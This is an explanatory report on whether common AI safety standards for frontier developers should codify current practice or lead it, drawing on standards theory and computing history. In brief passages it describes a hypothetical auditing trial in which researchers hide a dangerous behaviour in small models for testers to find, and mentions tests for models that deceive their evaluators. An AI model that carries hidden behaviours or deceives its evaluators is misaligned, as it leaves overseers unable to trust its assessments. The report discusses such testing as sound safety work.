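# Should common AI safety standards codify what developers already do, or lead it?

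## What a safety standard is and how it comes to bind a developer

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards are written rules for how companies test, secure and release AI systems. A standard can make an existing practice the norm for all companies, or it can introduce one that few or none of them follow yet. Which of these should come first became a practical question in 2026, when US states, the White House and AI companies were all working on rules for the whole industry.

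In outside testing, for example, people who do not work for the developer examine a new model before its release. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff. However, tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remain very hard to build.

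Some developers already allow independent testing. The British government's AI Security Institute tests new OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the White House wanted a US review to come first, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a declaration known as the Paris call, agreeing to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

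A legislature that wants one rule for every developer could reason that, since some leading developers already submit to outside tests, the others can too, and write those developers' practices into the rule. Or it could reason that models this capable need outside tests whoever makes them, and base the tests on the risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took something close to the second approach in recommendations he released on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would have the state set baseline standards in place of the companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

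A standard might require outside testing because some developers already do it, or because all of them should. Both reasons could support the same sentence in a statute, but more often they will lead to different requirements. A standard based on current practice requires the testing that already exists, including its gaps, while one based on what developers should do may require testing that nobody has tried.

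### Two definitions of a standard

The narrower definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for "common and repeated use", aimed at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". The wording of ISO/IEC (2004) is still current after a review that ended in February 2026. A note to the definition, reproduced by the Croatian standards body HZN, adds that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Because consolidated results already exist, the definition slightly favours writing down what is established. But experience includes accidents, and the note does not require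 that anyone has already acted on the lessons from them.

In a 2011 book, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli define standards more broadly, as any rules from expert bodies that prescribe, in law or in fact, the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. This definition doesn't require formal approval, so it includes documents from business consortia and open-source communities. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi compare the two definitions and choose the narrow one because the broad one covers too many different kinds of document.

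That choice suits their study, but it would leave out much of what matters for the most capable models. Roberts and Ziosi observe that guidance, benchmarks and technical reports from consortia and government institutes often function much like formal standards. A middle sense fits the AI debate better, in which a standard is a document that a recognised body or group has agreed on and that sets rules for repeated use. It is a *common* standard when several competing developers are all expected to meet it. Its *floor* is the lowest level of a practice that it allows.

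### The bodies that write standards

Formal standards bodies are the oldest and slowest of the organisations involved. ISO and IEC together account for about 80 percent of international product standards, according to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010). Technical experts draft standards in committees, and adoption takes a super-majority vote, so "consensus" does not require unanimity. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, each with one vote, and 25 observers. A standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Anybody with a stake may in principle take part, but one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to work on standards 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Several interviewees also said that OpenAI and some other advanced AI companies were largely absent.

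Those companies do more of their joint work in an industry consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, which began in 2023 as a non-profit. Its mandates include identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. A consortium like this has engineers who know the systems first-hand, but its drawback is that the companies writing the guidance will also have to follow it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and planned a new standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

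Government institutes have technical staff and no product to sell. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are equipped to contribute to international standards because they are state-backed, technocratic and focused on safety. The institutes test models and issue guidance, which developers can generally ignore. They also vary a good deal in strength. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

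A regulator differs from all of these because a legislature has given it the power to compel compliance. The same Associated Press report draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards that car manufacturers must meet. California's recommendations would give the state similar authority over AI developers, including the power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

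### Why some standards spread without enforcement

How much enforcement a standard needs depends largely on the problem it solves. In *International "Standards" and International Governance* (working paper 2000, journal article 2001), Abbott and Snidal use ideas from game theory to distinguish two situations.

Interoperability standards, which let products work together, solve a coordination problem. Railway gauge, the width between the rails, is the usual example. Two railways that want to run trains over each other's track both gain from using the same gauge. They may disagree over which gauge to use and who pays to relay the track, but once one has settled on a gauge, the other does best to match it, and then neither has a reason to change. Companies adopt such standards voluntarily because doing so opens a larger market and spares them compatibility problems.

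The other is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. Externality standards, which limit harm to others, address this problem. Pollution is the standard example. In a hypothetical case, two factories share a lake, and a filter costs its owner 3 and prevents damage worth 2 to each factory. If both install filters, each comes out 1 ahead (4 saved, 3 spent). If only one does, it loses 1 and its neighbour gains 2. Each factory is therefore better off by 1 without a filter, whatever its neighbour does, so without outside pressure neither installs one and neither gains anything. These figures don't count the damage to people who live on the lake but own no factory.

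AI safety standards mostly aim to limit externalities, the harms that fall on people other than the developer, rather than to make products work together. Roberts and Ziosi find little demand for interoperability standards among advanced AI developers, since one company's model does not have to fit another's, and they give this as a reason why some developers stay away from formal standards bodies. They argue that standards against externalities typically need some push from regulation, reputation or commerce. Outside testing fits this pattern because it takes up the developer's time and leaves the developer exposed, while much of the benefit goes to people whom a dangerous release would otherwise have harmed.

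The incentives are weak but not absent. A company in a prisoners' dilemma can sensibly ask for a rule that also binds its competitors. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Established companies may also support such rules to protect themselves against newcomers. The same article mentions a CDT paper that warns of these "regulatory moats". Companies that sell in many countries also have a reason to prefer one set of rules over several. None of this gives companies much reason to want strict rules.

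### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard is not legally binding on its own. The most direct way to make it binding is incorporation by reference, in which a statute or regulation refers to a document written by a private body and makes its contents a legal duty. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, three AI governance researchers, describe the usual American path, in which safety experts in an industry informally converge on good practice, private standards bodies turn some of it into standards, and regulators then adopt some of those standards. International bodies may harmonise the result across countries. European lawmakers often start with a generally worded statute, and standards fill in the detail later. Trade law adds some pressure to use international standards. World Trade Organization members must base technical regulations on them where they can, although Roberts and Ziosi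 note that the exceptions are broad.

The EU uses a second mechanism, the presumption of conformity. Under its AI Act, a company that follows the relevant standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC is presumed to comply with the legal requirements those standards cover. A company may ignore the standards, but then it has to demonstrate compliance another way, at its own expense and with less certainty about the outcome. Most companies will probably follow the standards because it is easier, so a legally optional standard has considerable force in practice. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models offers a similar inducement.

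Certification works through reputation and the market. An outside body checks a company against a standard and issues a certificate, which the company can show to customers. Companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called this an exception to generally low adoption. They also said that developers change their models constantly, so a model's certificate may soon lose its value, and it may make more sense to certify the organisation.

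Customers can require a certificate, or compliance with the standard behind it, by contract. Large buyers, including government agencies, sometimes make compliance a condition of placing an order, as Büthe and Mattli describe. A supplier that agrees to this and then departs from the standard is in breach of contract, even if no law requires compliance. Buyers have less leverage in AI than in trades where a few big retailers dominate, because the buyers of general-purpose models are spread across every sector and few of them can dictate terms. Insurers can apply similar pressure by making cover, or its price, depend on compliance with a standard.

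Courts can give a standard weight even where no statute or contract mentions it. Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and both sides may use published standards and industry custom as evidence of what that care required. A developer that had skipped a test in a recognised standard would have to explain why. Compliance helps a defendant but does not usually settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Regulators sometimes reason similarly. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly implied that laws it enforces may require following best practices and independent standards, or that doing so may at least help to show compliance.

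### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

In this report, "developers" means *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The Frontier Model Forum, for its own membership, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify, but it must keep improving its models as the threshold rises.

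In late 2026, the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document of 29 September, show the core of the group. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI in its report of the 3 December meeting, where the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* adds Amazon and Microsoft, and the Paris call adds Mistral and Cohere. Nvidia is better known for chips than for models, so exactly which companies belong in the group is debatable. No Chinese company appears among the accord's signatories or the Forum's listed members, which limits how common a standard agreed in either place could be.

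Most of the material for a common standard is currently in documents that these companies write for themselves. A *safety framework* is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, combines automated tests with deeper assessments by experts. These frameworks are not common standards, since each company writes its own and, unless a law intervenes, can revise it without anyone else's agreement. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

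## What it means for a standard to follow practice or to lead it

A *codifying standard* requires what some or most developers already do, while a *leading standard* requires more than any developer does when the standard is adopted. The two are harder to tell apart when developers' practices differ, as they usually do. A legislator who promises to write down existing practice could mean the practice of the least careful developer, the typical one or the best one, and the resulting rules would differ greatly.

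### Five developers and a testing rule

Suppose there are only five developers, and they give outsiders 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 days to test a new model before its release. The mean is 13 days and the median is 10.

A floor of 0 days would match the current minimum and change nothing. A floor of 10 days would match the middle developer, require the two below it to allow more time, and raise the mean to 16 days. A floor of 30 days would match the developer that allows the most time and require the other four to change. Only a floor above 30 days, such as 45, would lead all five developers.

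| Floor | Days each developer allows | Developers that change | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 | – | 13 |
| 10 | 10, 10, 10, 20, 30 | 2 | 16 |
| 30 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 4 | 30 |
| 45 | 45, 45, 45, 45, 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 10, and the leaders cut back | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 10 |

Floors of 10 and 30 days both count as codifying, even though a floor of 30 would be a big change for most of the group. For the developer that allows no testing, 30 days is nearly as new as 45. But because one developer already allows 30 days, a regulator can ask it what the testing costs and whether the last ten days ever turned up anything the first twenty missed, while nobody can answer those questions about 45 days.

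A single standard can also codify practice on one point and lead it on another. It might require 30 days of testing, which one developer already allows, and require that testers can inspect the model's internal workings, which none allows. A standard that leads practice when it is adopted can later fall behind it. If all five developers moved to 60 days of their own accord, a 45-day minimum that once exceeded what any of them allowed would be lower than what they all allow.

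### Drift down to the floor

The means for floors of 10 and 30 assume that no developer does less than before. This may be wrong for the floor of 10, because the developer that allowed 30 days may have done so partly to look more careful than its competitors. Once all five can say they meet the standard, the extra 20 days still delay each release but may earn less credit. If both leaders cut back to 10 days, the mean falls to 10, lower than it was with no standard.

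Even a partial drift toward the floor can lower the mean. Under a floor of 10 days, the bottom three developers allow a total of 30 days. The original total for all five was 65, so the mean drops below its starting point once the two leaders together allow less than 35 days, down from 50.

The arithmetic shows the effects of drift, but not whether it would happen. The leader chose 30 days when nobody required any, and some of its reasons, such as fear of being blamed for a disaster, would survive the new rule. The rule would also make any competitor that used to release untested models wait ten days, so the leader's caution would put it at less of a disadvantage.

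The mean may also be the wrong measure. Even after complete drift, the developer that used to allow no testing allows 10 days. The standard has still helped if most of the danger comes from the least careful developer, but it has made things worse if most of the danger comes from the most capable models and the companies that build them are the ones that used to test longest.

Peter Cihon, who wrote an early report on AI standards, expects them to be most useful at the lower end of such a range. He has remarked that standards spread good practices from the vanguard, where they develop, to everyone else, but have difficulty influencing the vanguard itself. On this view, standards would usually set a floor of 10 and only exceptionally one of 45. Cihon saw this as a particular problem for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because the best current practice there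 may not be good enough. He thought the obstacle could be overcome, but that an effective alignment standard would have to depart from this usual pattern.

### What "ready" can mean

When people argue about whether a practice is ready for a standard, they could be arguing about how many developers do it, whether it works, or whether anyone can do it at all. A practice can be ready in one of these senses and not in another.

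As a hypothetical example, all five developers might give each new model the same written exam on dangerous biology, though nobody has checked whether the scores predict how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. Their practice would show that the exam is feasible, but not that it works. A standard requiring the exam would be easy to agree on because developers would not have to change what they do. But it could do harm, because a low score would start to look like official evidence of safety and developers would have less reason to pay for a better test. The standard could still be useful if it also required developers to publish their scores, because researchers could then find out whether the exam measures anything.

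Now imagine that researchers hide a dangerous behaviour in several small models and ask outside testers to find it. The testers succeed far more often when they can inspect a model's internal workings than when they can only chat with it, and other groups repeat the trial with the same result. This is good evidence that such access helps, but no developer gives it to outsiders because they all worry about leaks. Whether developers could do so is partly open, since the small models in the trial held no trade secrets.

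Someone who judges readiness by adoption would standardise the exam and reject the inspections, which is the opposite of what the evidence supports. I think the evidence is the better guide to whether a rule will protect anyone.

Adoption shows that a practice is possible, but only for the companies that have adopted it. In the example of the five developers, one round of releases takes 65 days of outside testers' time. A floor of 30 days per developer would take 150 days, and a floor of 45 would take 225. If qualified testers can supply only 100 days, the five developers cannot all meet a floor of 30, even though one of them meets it today.

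*Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O'Sullivan, 2015), a review of research on standards, explains that formal standards bodies reserve full international standards for topics with the highest maturity and a high degree of consensus among member countries. For topics that are still developing, or on which members disagree, they publish lesser documents such as technical specifications. This arrangement is sensible, but consensus is not the same as evidence, and the biology exam could do well on consensus because everyone already uses it.

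### Older terms for early and late standards

Researchers who study standards have long had a vocabulary for timing. The best-known classification comes from Sherif (2001), in *A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology*. It places standards along an S-shaped curve of a technology's performance, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. Ho and O'Sullivan summarise the three types:

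- *Anticipatory standards* appear when a technology is new. They define the concepts and features that engineers need for trial versions. Bluetooth is an example.
- *Participatory standards* develop in step with the products, and each helps to refine the other. One example is V.90, the standard for modems that ran at 56 kilobits per second.
- *Responsive standards* come towards the end of the curve. They codify a product or service that has already sold with some success, or define the quality that buyers should expect.

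An anticipatory standard may include irrelevant detail because its writers don't yet know what the market needs, so Ho and O'Sullivan recommend a minimum set of features. If a standards body waits too long, companies may have already built incompatible versions and find it hard to agree on one, as happened with television transmission. Many standards combine more than one type. The GSM standard for mobile phones was partly anticipatory, since it laid out a platform for future growth, and partly participatory, since its developers used feedback from the market.

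Anticipatory standards, which are written ahead of the technology they cover, were once fashionable. Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards* reports that formal standards bodies turned to them in the late 1980s to keep up with the computing industry, hoping they would act as "change agents" and guide the market.

Responsive standards roughly correspond to codifying ones, and anticipatory standards to leading ones. The match is inexact because Sherif's types depend on the age of the technology, while codifying and leading depend on what developers do. A standard could codify a safety test that every developer runs, even if the models are still improving rapidly. A participatory standard can start by leading practice and end by codifying it, for example if two developers try out a draft for a year before anyone finalises it.

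The telecommunications examples are also a poor guide to how AI companies would react. Manufacturers had their own reasons to want an interoperability standard like Bluetooth, so its spread is weak evidence that AI companies would follow a safety standard that went beyond their current practice.

Standards are also called *leading-edge* if they guide innovation or target newly emerging risks, and *trailing-edge* if they deal with well-established problems. Roberts and Ziosi, citing a 2009 history of ISO by Craig Murphy and JoAnne Yates, write that ISO and similar bodies have moved from leading-edge to trailing-edge work since the 1990s because they struggled to respond to new technologies. Based largely on their interviews, Roberts and Ziosi advise these bodies to stay with trailing-edge work on AI and leave the technical detail to faster organisations.

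A standard can be leading-edge without leading practice, and it can lead practice without being leading-edge. A standard on the theft of computer files would be trailing-edge because the problem is old, but it would still lead if it required stronger protection than any AI developer has. If all five developers already ran the same new test for models that deceive their evaluators, a standard requiring that test would be leading-edge but would codify existing practice.

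### Force, form and speed

Debates about timing often get mixed up with debates about whether a standard should be mandatory. As the US National Academies note, voluntary standards often become mandatory when regulations refer to them. The text can stay the same when this happens, so whether the standard follows or leads practice need not change.

Both mandatory and voluntary standards can codify practice or lead it. A law that required 10 days of testing from the five developers would be mandatory and codify practice. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that it sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". A weakness of voluntary standards that lead practice is that the developers with the most to change can decline to sign them.

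A standard may also prescribe either a process or a result. Ho and O'Sullivan draw a related distinction between performance standards, which specify an outcome and leave the design open, and solution-describing standards, which specify how to achieve it and can restrict innovation more. "Give outside testers 45 days" is a process requirement. "Outside testers must fail to get instructions for a nerve agent from the model" is a result requirement, and it leads only if no developer's model would pass today. A legislature can demand a result that nobody yet knows how to achieve, but it can prescribe a process only if somebody can describe the steps.

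Speed is also a separate matter. Five developers could write down their shared practice in a month, or spend three years agreeing to go beyond it. But a quick process can upset the balance of producers and users on a standards committee. Yates said in an MIT Sloan article that this balance had been important for voluntary adoption because it assured the support of the main stakeholders, and that anything that jeopardises it is worrying.

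A slow process can also change whether a standard leads practice or follows it. A 45-day floor leads when the committee begins its work, but if two developers have moved to 45 days by the time the members vote, it codifies what those two do. Likewise, a committee that sets out to codify current practice may finish with a floor that every developer has already exceeded.

### State-of-the-art clauses

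A *state-of-the-art clause* requires the best methods known at the time instead of naming a method. It is the hardest case to classify as codifying or leading because it does both. If the five developers had to match the longest testing period in use, the minimum would be 30 days. If the best developer then moved to 40, the minimum would rise to 40 without anyone revising the standard. The clause would codify the best developer's practice and lead the other four. Japan's Top Runner programme used a similar idea, basing energy-efficiency targets on the best products on the market.

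The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* relies heavily on this device. Its signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to updates that keep it at least at that level. Once a model is on the market, they must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. A developer may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. Developers that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means also count as advancing the state of the art. A company whose testers found in 15 days everything that others found in 30 would have a good case under that provision.

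The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, notes that the Code defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", and argues that the expert community determines where that forefront lies. This definition covers more than what developers already do. The inspections of internal workings in the earlier example might qualify based on the research alone, and the clause would then be ahead of all five developers' practice.

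The European Commission presents the Code's safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices, which sounds like codifying what developers already do, while CSET places it far beyond what the industry does. The difference may come from wording, since both can be right if the Commission means the best methods known and CSET means what companies typically do.

The choice of meaning matters most when a leading developer cuts back. Suppose the best developer reduces its testing from 30 days to 20. A clause that requires the best practice in use would let the minimum fall to 20 days for everyone, but one that requires the best known method would keep it at 30, because the longer test would still be known to work as well as before.

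## The argument for codifying what developers already do

People who want standards to follow practice usually doubt that a committee can predict what will work. Engineers, economists and AI researchers have each defended parts of their case, which comes to four premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: Using a practice shows whether it works, better than a committee's judgement can.
- Premise 2: A mistaken standard is hard to undo once companies have adopted it.
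- Premise 3: Companies adopt a standard more readily if they can already do what it requires.
- Premise 4: Bodies that work by consensus are too slow to stay ahead of a fast-moving technology.
- Conclusion: A common standard should normally require what some or most developers already do.

The conclusion doesn't depend on all four premises. Someone who thinks bad standards are easy to repeal could still object to wasting several years on one. But each premise has a weak point, and some of the best-known evidence for Premise 1 counts against Premise 2.

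### Use shows what works

The usual example comes from computer networking, where two sets of rules for connecting computers from different manufacturers competed in the 1980s. TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the internet, came from a small group of researchers working for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. An ISO committee began a more complete design, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in 1977. The historian Andrew Russell tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013).

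OSI had nearly all the official support. IBM and other large computer makers invested in it, and General Motors wanted to use it to link dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet protocols, which they saw as non-standard American technology.

Even the US government, which had funded TCP/IP, backed OSI. It adopted a purchasing rule called GOSIP on 15 February 1989 and enforced it from 15 August 1990, according to the technical report *GOSIP overview*. Federal agencies buying network products had to specify OSI protocols. A contemporary trade report, *2750 GOSIP*, described the rule as forcing TCP/IP into retirement, but predicted that TCP/IP products would stay popular for a few years because they were "available and proven".

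OSI's committees moved slowly. Anyone with an interest could take part, and delegates even argued over whether to write "will comply" or "should comply". Computer engineers and telephone engineers wanted incompatible ways of sending data, so the committees included both as options, which made the design larger and more complicated. ISO did not publish the basic model until 1984. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

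Meanwhile, anyone who needed to connect different computers could install TCP/IP for free. In September 1994 the US standards agency, NIST, proposed dropping the OSI requirement, in line with a federal panel's recommendation (Medin, 1994, *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*). NIST's final notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), ended a mandate that the government had enforced for less than five years. It let agencies choose other open standards, including those of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols.

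*The Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026; Bradner, 1996) described the aim of the IETF's process as "recognizing and adopting generally-accepted practices" and required evidence of use before a specification could advance through three levels of maturity. To move from the first level, Proposed Standard, to the second, a specification needed at least two independent implementations that worked with each other, written from different code bases, and enough successful experience of running them. Any feature that had not been demonstrated in two implementations had to be removed. The top level required significant use.

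In practice the IETF was less strict than this sounds. A Proposed Standard usually needed no implementation, and most specifications never got any further, as Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011) acknowledged in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*. Their document, RFC 6410, merged the top two levels and replaced the formal report on whether implementations worked together with a requirement for at least two independent implementations in widespread use. A proposed replacement by Salz and Bradner (2026), *The Internet Standards Process*, keeps "prior implementation and testing" as a goal but still usually requires neither at the entry level. It had reached its working group's last call by July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*.

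Most internet standards of recent decades have the status of proposals, and engineers found out how good they were by using them. This is a reason to try a specification before giving it the highest status, but not to wait for an established practice before writing anything down.

Programming languages offer a second kind of evidence, because their committees have sometimes put tried and untried features into the same document. The first committee to standardise C wanted to "incorporate valuable new ideas" without disrupting the language, according to the later charter *Programming Language C*. In 1994 its successors added a stricter principle, that they should codify existing practice to fix evident deficiencies and accept only ideas that somebody had already tried. Sebor (2022), in *Interpreting the C23 Charter*, complained that a significant number of recent proposals violated this principle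 and a related one, to avoid invention.

The best-known invention in C's early history was a keyword called "noalias". It let a programmer promise that no other name in the program referred to the same memory, so that the compiler could produce faster code. People doing heavy numerical work wanted it, and the committee voted it in late, in December 1987 (Jones, 1988, *Noalias trivia question*). Dennis Ritchie, who created C, attacked it the following March in *noalias comments to X3J11* (1988). In a note on the draft text, Ritchie explained that its model was wrong because the promise should be about what a pointer can point to, not about the object itself. In April the committee considered repairing the feature but decided to remove it.

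This is weaker evidence for Premise 1 than it looks. An expert found the fault in "noalias" by reading the draft, so finding it didn't take years of use. Ritchie thought, in a later post, that a defensible version might have been possible with more work and lobbying. In 1999 C got a related keyword, "restrict", which attaches the promise to pointers.

The "export" feature of C++ fits the premise better, because building it revealed difficulties that the experts on the standards committee had missed. C++ has templates, which are patterns that the compiler fills in to produce code for different types of data. "Export" was supposed to let programmers compile a template separately from the code that used it. The committee included it in the 1998 standard before anyone had built a compiler that supported it. The Edison Design Group, a small compiler company, later built the first one. In *Why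 We Can't Afford Export* (2003), Herb Sutter and Tom Plum reported that the work took about three person-years and argued that the feature did not bring the benefits users expected. The committee kept the feature at the time but left it out of the next major standard, in 2011.

The networking case is harder to interpret, because TCP/IP had other advantages besides having been tried. Noel Chiappa, who took part in the internet's early development, thinks Russell's account is accurate but concentrates too much on the standards process. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) stresses that TCP/IP had a head start in users, and that a network is more useful when it connects more people. Government money also helped, as ARPA paid researchers to put TCP/IP into popular operating systems. Some of TCP/IP's early spread was also mandatory, because ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network on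 1 January 1983 and contractors had to switch to stay connected.

In 1975, an international group that included Vint Cerf, later one of TCP/IP's two main designers, submitted a protocol to the telephone industry's standards committee. The protocol used the same general method of sending data that the internet now uses, but the committee rejected it as too risky and untested. This is awkward for supporters of codifying, because a committee that insisted on proven practice turned down what proved to be the better approach. They can reply that the rejection did little lasting harm, since Cerf went to ARPA and developed his ideas there with a small community that could try them out, but that reply only works if somebody is willing to fund the trial.

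### Mistakes are hard to undo

The economic version of Premise 2 started with Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which argued that the familiar keyboard layout won because of early accidents. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. On David's account, hardly anyone switched to the rival Dvorak layout, patented in the 1930s, even though it was faster and US Navy experiments had shown that the gain would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

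W. Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each technology is also worth 1 more for every user it already has. At first people follow their own tastes. But once A is ahead by five users, even someone who prefers B does better with A, because the lead is worth 5 and the difference in taste is only 4. From then on everyone chooses A. Chance will eventually give one technology such a lead, and it need not be the one that is better in the long run.

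In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence. They found that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. A more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining QWERTY typists on Dvorak. They also argued that when the gains from switching to a better standard exceed the costs, somebody can usually profit by organising the switch, for example by giving away the new product or paying for the training. A costly old standard may therefore survive because replacing it would cost even more.

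Their point about profit is less persuasive for safety. If a better test of AI models would mainly protect outsiders, no company can collect most of the gain from introducing it. But Arthur's mechanism is also weaker here, because a safety test does not become much more useful to one developer when others run it too. If AI safety standards do outlast their usefulness, it will more likely be because legislators cite them, auditors train on them and companies organise departments around them.

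The computing cases also give Premise 2 little support. The C committee removed "noalias" in about four months, the US government dropped its OSI mandate within five years, and the C++ committee took 13 years to remove "export". All three were fairly easy to abandon because few people depended on them.

The internet's addressing system has been much harder to replace. Its designers did not anticipate how many addresses the network would need, so engineers defined a successor, IPv6, in 1996. IPv6 carried about 1 percent of internet traffic by 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum. Its share has grown a good deal since, but the old version is still in use. The old version was a working, widely used design rather than a committee's untested invention, and its success supports Premise 1.

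Lock-in therefore seems to be a bigger danger for standards that succeed, and a standard that codifies existing practice is more likely to succeed. If all developers already run a mediocre test, writing it into law may entrench it more firmly than a committee could entrench an ambitious test that nobody runs. Premise 2 is a good reason to make any standard easy to revise, but a weak reason to prefer standards that codify existing practice.

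### Companies adopt what they can already do

A company that already runs a safety test has people who know how to run it and a budget for it. Competitors can copy the procedure or hire the people. If a standard requires something untried, every company first has to work out how to comply.

When suppliers don't implement part of a standard, users can't rely on it. For years, only compilers built on the Edison Design Group's software supported "export", so programmers who wanted their code to work with other compilers had to avoid a feature that was officially part of the language. OSI had a similar problem with buyers. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, said a computing manager had to choose between TCP/IP, which was free and only had to be loaded, and OSI, which was more complete and elaborate but expensive.

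O'Keefe and colleagues base a proposal for AI on this premise. They want safety researchers and developers to push the best practices for the most advanced systems along the usual American path, from informal agreement to technical standard to law. Companies may now describe the same practice vaguely or carry it out differently. A standard would make it precise enough to enforce by law and for newcomers to adopt with less trial and error. Specialists who knew the standard could also take their skills between companies. US law gives special antitrust protection to genuine standard-setting, so competitors run less legal risk when they work on safety this way.

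O'Keefe and colleagues do not suggest waiting until the practices are finished, because institutions take years to build and they doubt that anyone could simply add standardisation after researchers had solved the safety problems. They would like a new body if the existing ones prove inadequate. It would be able to start or update a standard very quickly, publish it free, and tell readers how much the standard reduces the worst risks when a company applies it properly.

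It would be difficult to tell readers how much risk a practice removes, since wide adoption does not show this. Peter Cihon, commenting on the proposal, wondered how much support its list of candidate practices had among safety experts, and suggested a regular survey asking them to rate each practice's maturity. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that company employees make up a large share of standards committees, which raises the risk that the industry will write rules to suit itself. They also admit that the system favours uniformity over experiment. If developers all adopt the same test, nobody finds out whether another would have been better.

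Critics can accept that companies adopt familiar practices more easily and still ask why this should decide what a standard requires, since the easiest standard to adopt is one that changes nothing. Compulsion can also help get a standard adopted. ARPA got its contractors to switch to TCP/IP because it controlled a network they needed. The government had much less control over what agencies ran under the OSI mandate, which governed what they specified when they bought equipment. But TCP/IP already existed and worked when ARPA ordered contractors to use it, and an order to do something nobody knew how to do would have been harder to carry out.

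### Consensus bodies are slow

For AI, the main evidence for Premise 4 is Roberts and Ziosi's interview study. ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard, which is already slow, and AI standards take longer because so many industries and civil society groups have a stake in them. Many of the newer participants could not attend consistently, and their replacements reopened questions that the committee had almost settled. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, which is as long as the quickest standards take to write.

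ISO and IEC have shortcuts. An outside organisation can write a specification and submit it for approval, and some drafts can go through a fast track. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with AI development, and they worry that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

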